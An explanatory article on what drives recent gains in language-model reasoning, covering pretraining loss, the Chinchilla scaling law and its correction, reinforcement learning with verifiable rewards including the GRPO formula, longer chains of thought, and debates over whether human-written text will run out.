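# What drives recent gains in AI reasoning, and whether a shortage of data could stop them

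## How language models are trained and what can be scaled up

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a network of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training finds good values for them. Between 2023 and late 2026, these models became far better at reasoning, which here means solving problems in mathematics, programming and science that take several steps. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit bigger and better training on text, some credit a later stage of training on problems with checkable answers, and some credit the longer time that models now spend on each answer. A related question is whether developers will run out of human-written text and, if they do, whether progress would level off.

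### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long, rare word is several. The 14.8 trillion tokens that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train one of its models come to roughly 11 trillion words, according to *What Happens During Model Pre-Training*, an explainer by the data vendor AfterQuery. The ratio of tokens to words depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so different companies' token counts are only roughly comparable.

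Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes a stretch of text from a very large collection and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for trillions of tokens over a whole run. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model.

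Pretraining loss measures how well the stage has gone. It is the average error of the base model in predicting held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe: take the probability that the model assigned to each actual token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average. Suppose a held-out passage goes on with the three tokens "snow fell overnight", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Then

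loss = (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.1) / 3 = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.46

A lower loss is better. A model that gave "overnight" a probability of 0.4, with the other two probabilities unchanged, would have a loss of 1.00. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The original model's perplexity is about 4.3, which means that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

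Predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An ideal code stores a token of probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it into fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data. Not everyone accepts this strong claim about the importance of pretraining.

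A loss figure can only be interpreted relative to the text it was measured on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that changing the tokenizer or data set changes the score, which makes it hard to compare companies. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published losses come from a fixed sample of the company's own code. A model could improve faster or slower on that sample than on novels.

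### From base model to reasoning model

A base model continues text. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or another exam question, since its training text contains plenty of both. Developers therefore train it further. Mid-training, a loosely used term, usually means more next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text, often heavy in mathematics, code and long documents. Post-training is everything after that. It typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The important kind for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt automatically, for example by running code the model wrote, and training reinforces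 the attempts that pass.

Researchers describe the contribution of the later training stages differently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. Much of the dispute is about whether the later stages teach models new skills or give them access to skills they already have.

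Models that have gone through this training write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the model can build on an earlier step, check it, or drop it and start again. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and fifty times as much if a long chain of thought brings the total to 50,000. The computation a model uses each time it answers is called inference compute. Since 2025, some systems have set this amount themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that responds quickly to some questions and works longer on others.

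Inference compute can also be used to generate several separate answers to the same question. Researchers then report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This measure can make a model look better than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, but someone still has to find the correct answer among the twenty.

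### Five quantities that can grow

A model's size is its number of parameters, N. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the N that determines compute is the number of active parameters.

The amount of training text, D, is measured in tokens. Developers can increase it by collecting more human writing, training on the same text more than once, or adding synthetic data, which is text written or rewritten by a model. Repeated training on the output of earlier models can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Data exhaustion is the point at which a single training run would use the whole effective stock of public human-written text.

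Pretraining compute, C, follows from those two:

C = 6ND

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2N FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice that, 4N. Multiplying the sum by D tokens gives the formula, which is accurate to within ten or twenty per cent for the models below. Models can also improve without a larger C. Better algorithms or better text raise compute efficiency, so a given level of performance takes less computation. This seems to matter a great deal at present. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than 200 times the computation used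 to train Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021.

Reinforcement learning compute is a separate budget. The model has to write each attempt before it can learn from it, so a large part of the money goes into generating text. As input, developers need tasks whose results they can check. The last quantity is inference compute. Users can increase it without further training, unlike the other four, and they pay for it again with every answer.

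### The scaling law of 2022

A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it has to decide beforehand how to split a compute budget C between model size N and training tokens D. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size. By their estimate, a company with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on around 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

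*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the advice was wrong. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, using fewer tokens for larger models. For every budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size and rose on either side of it. As the budget grew, the best N and the best D grew at nearly the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times as large. The team traced part of the disagreement to how the 2020 study measured loss. It had taken losses midway through runs whose learning rate, the size of each adjustment, followed a schedule for a longer run. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned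 for that length, which biased the result towards larger models.

They also fitted a formula to all their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because real text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

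The form of the equation has held up better than its original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the law. They found that the original constants did not match the data. Those constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, and their error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding in the published version made the fit worse.

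| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants carry real uncertainty (the standard error on B alone is about 1,290), but they bring the formula back into line with the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule follows from a little calculus. Holding 6ND fixed and minimising L gives the condition

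αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that at the optimum the two penalties, each multiplied by its exponent, are equal. The best ratio D/N then changes with compute as C to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Because α and β are nearly the same, that power is close to zero, and the ratio hardly moves as budgets grow, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out.

DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model that had the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as many training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The last three columns of this table apply the corrected law to four models to show where the gain came from. The losses for GPT-3 and Llama 3 are only illustrative, because those models used different text and tokenizers.

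| Model | N | D | D/N | 6ND (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

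Gopher was so large that its size penalty was small, and most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Under the same law, halving the size penalty takes about 7.3 times the parameters and halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times the tokens, so halving both takes nearly fifty times the compute. Larger models also need more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Much of the worry about a data shortage starts from projections like these.

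### Why developers left the rule behind

The law of 2022 shows how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. At two FLOP per parameter per token, Chinchilla would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce ten trillion tokens for users, more than twice what its training took. A model of 8 billion parameters would need about a ninth of that. Companies with many users therefore train a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule suggests, and accept a slightly higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice, called overtraining, as a deliberate choice to get a small model that takes less compute to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model in the table, which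 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, where the rule would give about 200 billion. Long chains of thought add to the reasons for overtraining, since they multiply the tokens that each answer takes. Overtraining also uses up text much faster than following the law of 2022 would.

The rule has other limits. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large models to compare, and they fitted the law to runs that made less than one full pass through the data, so it does not cover repeated text. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the text; Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better data lowered it. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026), which links N and D differently, predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla form's error on one full collection of runs, although the two were almost equally accurate on the predictions that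 extrapolated furthest. The law is no longer a recipe for choosing model size and amount of text, but its equation is still the usual way to express the expected gain from increasing either.

### Loss and capability indices

Loss is a property of the base model, so it does not reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning or of a chain of thought. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to measure what a finished model can do. A single benchmark cannot track progress over many years because the best models eventually get nearly every task right. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score.

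The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research institute Epoch AI. It joins 41 benchmarks by means of the models that took more than one of them. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a newer model that succeeds on the harder test gets a higher score even if it never took the easy one. Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve:

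expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit estimates all three together, so an old model's estimated capability can shift a little when new results are added.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete in tests by the evaluator METR, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and a specialised model can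 score low but still be excellent in its own field.

More reinforcement learning or a longer chain of thought can raise the index without changing the base model's loss, so the two measures are useful together. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, later models score higher on the index than earlier ones with the same base-model loss. A lower loss suggests a stronger starting point, and Kaplan uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody has a formula for how much a given drop in loss will improve reasoning.

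### Chronology

Epoch AI and OpenAI supply the exact days for the models of 2025.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview) | OpenAI |
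| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

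## The main views and where they part

Few people accept only one of the three explanations for the gains since 2023. Some researchers expect the supply of human-written text to limit future progress, while others expect developers to find replacements for it.

### Pretraining comes first

Pachocki thinks most of the techniques in a modern AI system are ways to use the intelligence of a good predictor. In his view, the system only looks from the outside like ordinary software, with a separate technique behind each ability.

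His argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this equivalence makes a pretraining run a direct search for a better compressor. The next step, which is controversial, is that much text is the output of some process, such as a calculation, a legal argument or a game of chess, and that a predictor that can carry out the process needs fewer bits to store the result. For example, in the line "17 × 24 = 408", a model that can predict only that the answer has three digits has to spread its probability over 900 candidates, so storing the answer takes about 9.8 bits. A model that can multiply might give 408 a probability of 0.99, which reduces this to about 0.01 bits. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist before Pachocki, made the same point in 2023 with the example of a detective novel, where a model has to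 have followed the plot to predict the murderer's name on the last page.

The multiplication example also shows why small changes in loss can matter. If a page of 1,000 tokens contains one such calculation, learning to multiply lowers the average loss on that page by only about 0.007, which is barely visible on a chart. But a model could get the same drop by learning something trivial, such as how a website formats its dates, so we cannot infer from the size of a drop what the model has learnt.

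The second part of the case is that reinforcement learning depends on the base model. It strengthens successful attempts, so the base model has to succeed at least occasionally for the training to work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models, in mid-2023, unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. He also reports that, with better pretraining, the company's models have become much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. This counts against the view that the later stages of training deserve all the credit.

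The same essay claims more broadly that growing computing power drives progress in AI and that researchers discover new algorithms along the way. This claim gives less support to the view that pretraining in particular drives the gains, because reinforcement learning also runs on large computers.

Raschka holds a milder version of the view. He argues that pretraining never stopped improving, but most of the attention in 2025 went to RLVR because pretraining was boring. He expects some future gains to come from equally unglamorous work, like deciding how much code to put into the training text. Recent figures support him. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

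### Reinforcement learning comes first

Those who credit reinforcement learning for recent gains compare models with the same pretraining loss, because pretraining can be essential without explaining why one model is better than the last. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rise from 127 to 149, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Lower loss cannot explain that rise, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

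Kaplan's position is more moderate than the slogan. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan worries that companies under such a limit would pretrain smaller models and push reinforcement learning harder, which could be less safe. His argument assumes that reinforcement learning is a powerful source of gains, but not that it is a larger source than pretraining.

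In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, Redwood Research judged in May 2025 that an extra dollar spent on scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to bring better returns than one spent on scaling up pretraining. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and Redwood guessed that most of the improvement came from this increase. The timing of recent gains also suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to them. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because the measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning unusually well.

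David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make the most ambitious case for training models on their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people can become competent at many things but probably cannot surpass people at the most important ones, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what anyone has written down. They add that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They think a strong model needs data that improves as the model does, and that only the model's own experience can supply it.

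Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a hundred million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof generated about a thousand times as many proofs as humans had supplied, which supports their argument about the quantity of data, but it needed the human proofs to get started.

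Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of actions, such as exam results for a tutoring system, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or measured strength for a new material. If an expert instead scores a plan before anyone has tried it, they argue, the system can never learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They apply the same argument to ways of thinking. A machine that had learnt to imitate human reasoning 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and it could have found better explanations only by testing its ideas against the world.

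Reinforcement learning's earlier successes came in closed worlds with clear rewards, such as chess, Go and video games, and Silver and Sutton admit that those systems never extended to open-ended problems. They propose a reward function that takes a loose goal from the user, such as getting fitter, and turns it into a combination of measurable signals, which the user can correct over time. This proposal was still a sketch in 2025. RLVR on mathematics and code is much closer to the closed worlds, so its success supports their argument only for problems with clear rewards.

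### Longer thinking comes first

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that companies turned to reinforcement learning and asks how much they gained from it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, he describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI increased by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. He sees little further scaling of pretraining since then. GPT-4.5 increased it by another factor of ten, and OpenAI quietly retired the model.

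Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers better without making them longer, and it can also teach the model to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. Ord holds that most of the gains have come from the second route, and that this matters because a longer chain of thought takes extra computation every time the model answers. The number of tokens needed also rises steeply, because scores tend to go up by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. Starting from a 1,000-token answer, three such gains would take 10,000, then 100,000, then a million tokens.

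Ord also thinks that part of the gain was a one-off. When companies began training reasoning models, reinforcement learning was a tiny share of their training compute, so they could increase it enormously at little cost. If it started at 1% of the compute used for pretraining, a hundredfold increase would only about double total training compute, but the next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about fifty. Reinforcement learning also gives the model little information per attempt. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token, while a pass or fail at the end of a chain of 20,000 tokens carries at most one bit of information.

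This argument is strongest as a description of the first reasoning models. It is weaker as a forecast, because the cost of a token falls as hardware and algorithms improve. Developers can also train the next model on the current one's best long answers, so that it reaches the same results with fewer tokens. If they do this well, the new model keeps gains that at first required extra inference compute. Pachocki's remark about models that are smarter without written reasoning suggests that something like this may be happening, though he credits better pretraining. Ord is right that companies have not kept multiplying pretraining compute as they did before 2023, but the loss of OpenAI's base models has still fallen quickly in 2026.

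### Data is the limit

Sutskever gave the best-known statement of this view in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024. He said that compute keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, a stock built up over a long time that developers can burn only once. He concluded that pretraining in its familiar form would end.

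The scaling law of 2022 makes the argument precise. If the number of training tokens D stops growing, a company can still train a larger model and shrink the size penalty A/N^α. However large the model becomes, though, the loss stays above

E + B/D^β

because nothing in the law except more data reduces the last term. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, worked through this case for Epoch AI. They found that training ever larger models on a fixed stock of text could be worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute, after which the gains level off. They expected developers to reach the end of the stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

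In the same talk, Sutskever named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as things that might come next, and he did not predict that AI as a whole would stop improving. He later moved the argument away from the amount of text. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much larger computers. He stressed that models generalise far worse than people do. They do very well on tests but make elementary mistakes when used for real work, and he suspected that companies had designed their reinforcement learning with the tests in mind. On this account, a shortage of text is a symptom of poor generalisation, because a learner as good as a person would not need the whole internet.

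A finite stock of text would cause a slowdown only if the substitutes for it also fell short. The best argument that they will is that a model writing new training text can draw only on what it has already learnt, so it cannot add new facts about the world. Silver and Sutton partly agree, since they expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. Practice on tasks does bring in new information, but only where somebody can check the result. For history, law, medicine and most of everyday life, human writing is still the main record a model can learn from.

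### Data can be replaced

Villalobos and colleagues accept most of the case for a limit but still expect developers to get past it. They reason that the leading laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data, and that money and talent would shift to the problem as data became scarce. They name three routes, without claiming to know which will work: synthetic data, other kinds of data such as images and video, and methods that learn more from each token.

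The argument about information also has an answer. Text can imply far more than it states, much as a few axioms imply endless theorems, and a model can use computation to draw out those implications. A program that checks the model's work also adds information. If a model writes a hundred solutions to a problem and a program finds the three that are right, the program has supplied knowledge the model did not have. Training on those three can improve the model even though it wrote every word itself. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs are the clearest case.

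The weak point is tasks whose results a program cannot check. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields like mathematics and coding, so the question is how far skills learned there spread to other fields. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which models become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap remains between those tasks and real work. He thinks this unlikely, because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed with the scenario and added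 that weak judgement, or a poor ability to check their own work, could keep holding models back even as they improve elsewhere.

### Which views can be true together

The first three views are about why the models of 2026 reason better than those of 2023, and the other two are about what happens when the supply of human text stops growing. Someone can therefore hold one view from each group without contradiction.

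Among the explanations of past gains, pretraining and reinforcement learning are hard to separate because each makes the other more valuable. It therefore makes little sense to ask which matters more overall, but one can still ask which improved in a given year. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, interprets OpenAI's figures this way. He thinks the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If he is right, Kaplan's examples and Pachocki's recent losses concern different years.

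The dispute over whether reinforcement learning or longer thinking drives the gains is partly about how to divide the credit. A base model might score 40% with answers of 1,000 tokens and, after reinforcement learning, 45% at the same length and 75% with 30,000 tokens. One person credits training with all 35 points, because the base model could not have used 30,000 tokens well. Another credits training with 5 points and longer thinking with 30. Both accept the same measurements, so they disagree about something real only when they predict how much more reinforcement learning would raise the score at a fixed length, or how much compute the next gain will require.

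The two views about the future are compatible in their weak forms. Everyone agrees that the stock of human text is finite, and Villalobos and colleagues think that it will run out but that substitutes will probably work. The views conflict only in their strong forms, which differ on whether anything will replace human text in time.

The most pessimistic combination of views from the two groups is that all the gains depend on pretraining and nothing can replace the text. Progress would then slow in every field at once. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. His optimism and his view of past gains together require substitutes for the text that keep lowering pretraining loss, and mathematics exercises might not be enough. Silver and Sutton expect rapid progress despite a shortage of human data because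 they expect experience to take over as the source of learning. Ord's view is compatible with either answer about data, because plentiful training text would not make long chains of thought any cheaper to run, and a shortage would make companies depend on them even more.

### What each view implies for 2027 and 2028

Pachocki has made the most specific forecasts. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he dates the first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences from the arguments above.

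| View | What to expect by the end of 2028 if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining comes first | Loss keeps falling, and each large drop brings new abilities, including in fields where nobody can check answers automatically | Models with unchanged loss improve as fast as models with lower loss |
| Reinforcement learning comes first | Scores keep rising among models with the same loss, and gains spread from mathematics and code to longer and messier tasks | Companies greatly increase reinforcement learning and scores barely move |
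| Longer thinking comes first | The best results need ever more tokens, and gains from reinforcement learning shrink once it takes up much of the training budget | New models beat old ones with the same number of tokens or fewer |
| Data is the limit | Improvements in loss slow down as the largest training runs approach the whole stock of text, most of all outside mathematics and code | Loss on varied text keeps falling although developers add little new human writing |
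| Data can be replaced | Companies spend much more on data, the share of synthetic and repeated text grows, and progress does not slow | Loss stalls or models lose variety in spite of that spending |

Some of these outcomes will be hard for outsiders to see because companies seldom publish losses or token counts. The losses OpenAI has published were measured only on code, so they would not show a stall on other kinds of text.

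### Where the views disagree

Once the differences of emphasis and bookkeeping are out of the way, eight disagreements remain:

1. How much of the improvement between 2022 and 2026 came from better pretraining, and how much from reinforcement learning?
2. Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities, or does it bring out abilities that the base model already had?
3. How much further can companies scale reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought before the cost becomes too high?
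4. Did pretraining improve because of more compute, better algorithms or better data? If algorithms did most of the work, a fixed stock of text is less of an obstacle.
5. When would a single training run use the whole effective stock of public human-written text?
6. How much can developers gain by training on the same text repeatedly, or by finding human data that they have not yet used?
7. Can synthetic data teach a model something new, or does training on it lead to model collapse?
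8. If practice on checkable tasks takes over from human text, will developers run short of good tasks instead?

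## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches reasoning

Several of these disagreements depend on what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does to a model. The training runs for thousands of rounds, and in each round the model attempts a task several times.

### One round of training

A model in training might be asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The developers have stored the answer, 24, but no worked solution. The model writes eight attempts, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differ because the program picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A checker compares each final answer with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning, so an attempt that reached 24 through two mistakes that cancelled out gets the same reward as a sound one.

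For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. In mathematics, developers take extra steps to get answers that a program can compare. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of an answer of the form (a + √b)/c. The team used a language model to rewrite such questions to ask for a + b + c, so the checker only had to compare whole numbers.

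A reward of 1 means little by itself, because success on a problem that the model nearly always solves is hardly news. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), therefore scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and A_i is the score, which researchers call the advantage. Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The rarer an outcome is within its group, the further its score lies from zero:

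| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score if correct | Score if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The training program gives every token in an attempt the score of the whole attempt. It then changes the parameters to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If a successful attempt includes a mistake that the model later corrected, the update reinforces the mistake too. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts their effects add up, while the effects of irrelevant steps largely cancel out.

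### The full formula

The scores go into a larger expression, which training tries to make as large as possible. In the version that DeepSeek used for its R1 models, it is the average over questions of

(1/G) Σ_i [ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL ]

where ρ_i = π_θ(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q).

π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability that the model now gives to writing attempt o_i in reply to question q, and π_old(o_i | q) is the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. Their ratio, ρ_i, starts at 1 and moves as training goes on. It is there because generating text is slow, so developers collect many attempts at once and learn from them in portions. DeepSeek's program collected 8,192 attempts and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the model had already changed 15 times since writing them.

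The terms min and clip limit how far one batch of attempts can push the model. Making a good attempt more likely stops increasing the expression once the attempt is 1 + ε times as likely as before, and making a bad attempt less likely stops increasing it once the attempt is 1 − ε times as likely. *DAPO* points out that with the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Unusual tokens, which might begin a new approach, therefore become more likely only slowly. In the DAPO team's early runs, the attempts at some questions became nearly identical, and raising the upper limit to 1.28 helped to keep them varied.

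The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how much that counts. If an attempt has become twice as likely as it was under the reference copy, D_KL is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which made the penalty tiny next to scores of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates. The DAPO team dropped the term, reasoning that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

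GRPO's main advantage is that it takes less computation than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is especially hard with a long chain of thought, because the first model may later revise what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group average. GRPO doesn't seem to be essential, though. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

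### No correct attempt, no signal

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the work of writing them. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when all eight succeed, but then it had little left to learn.

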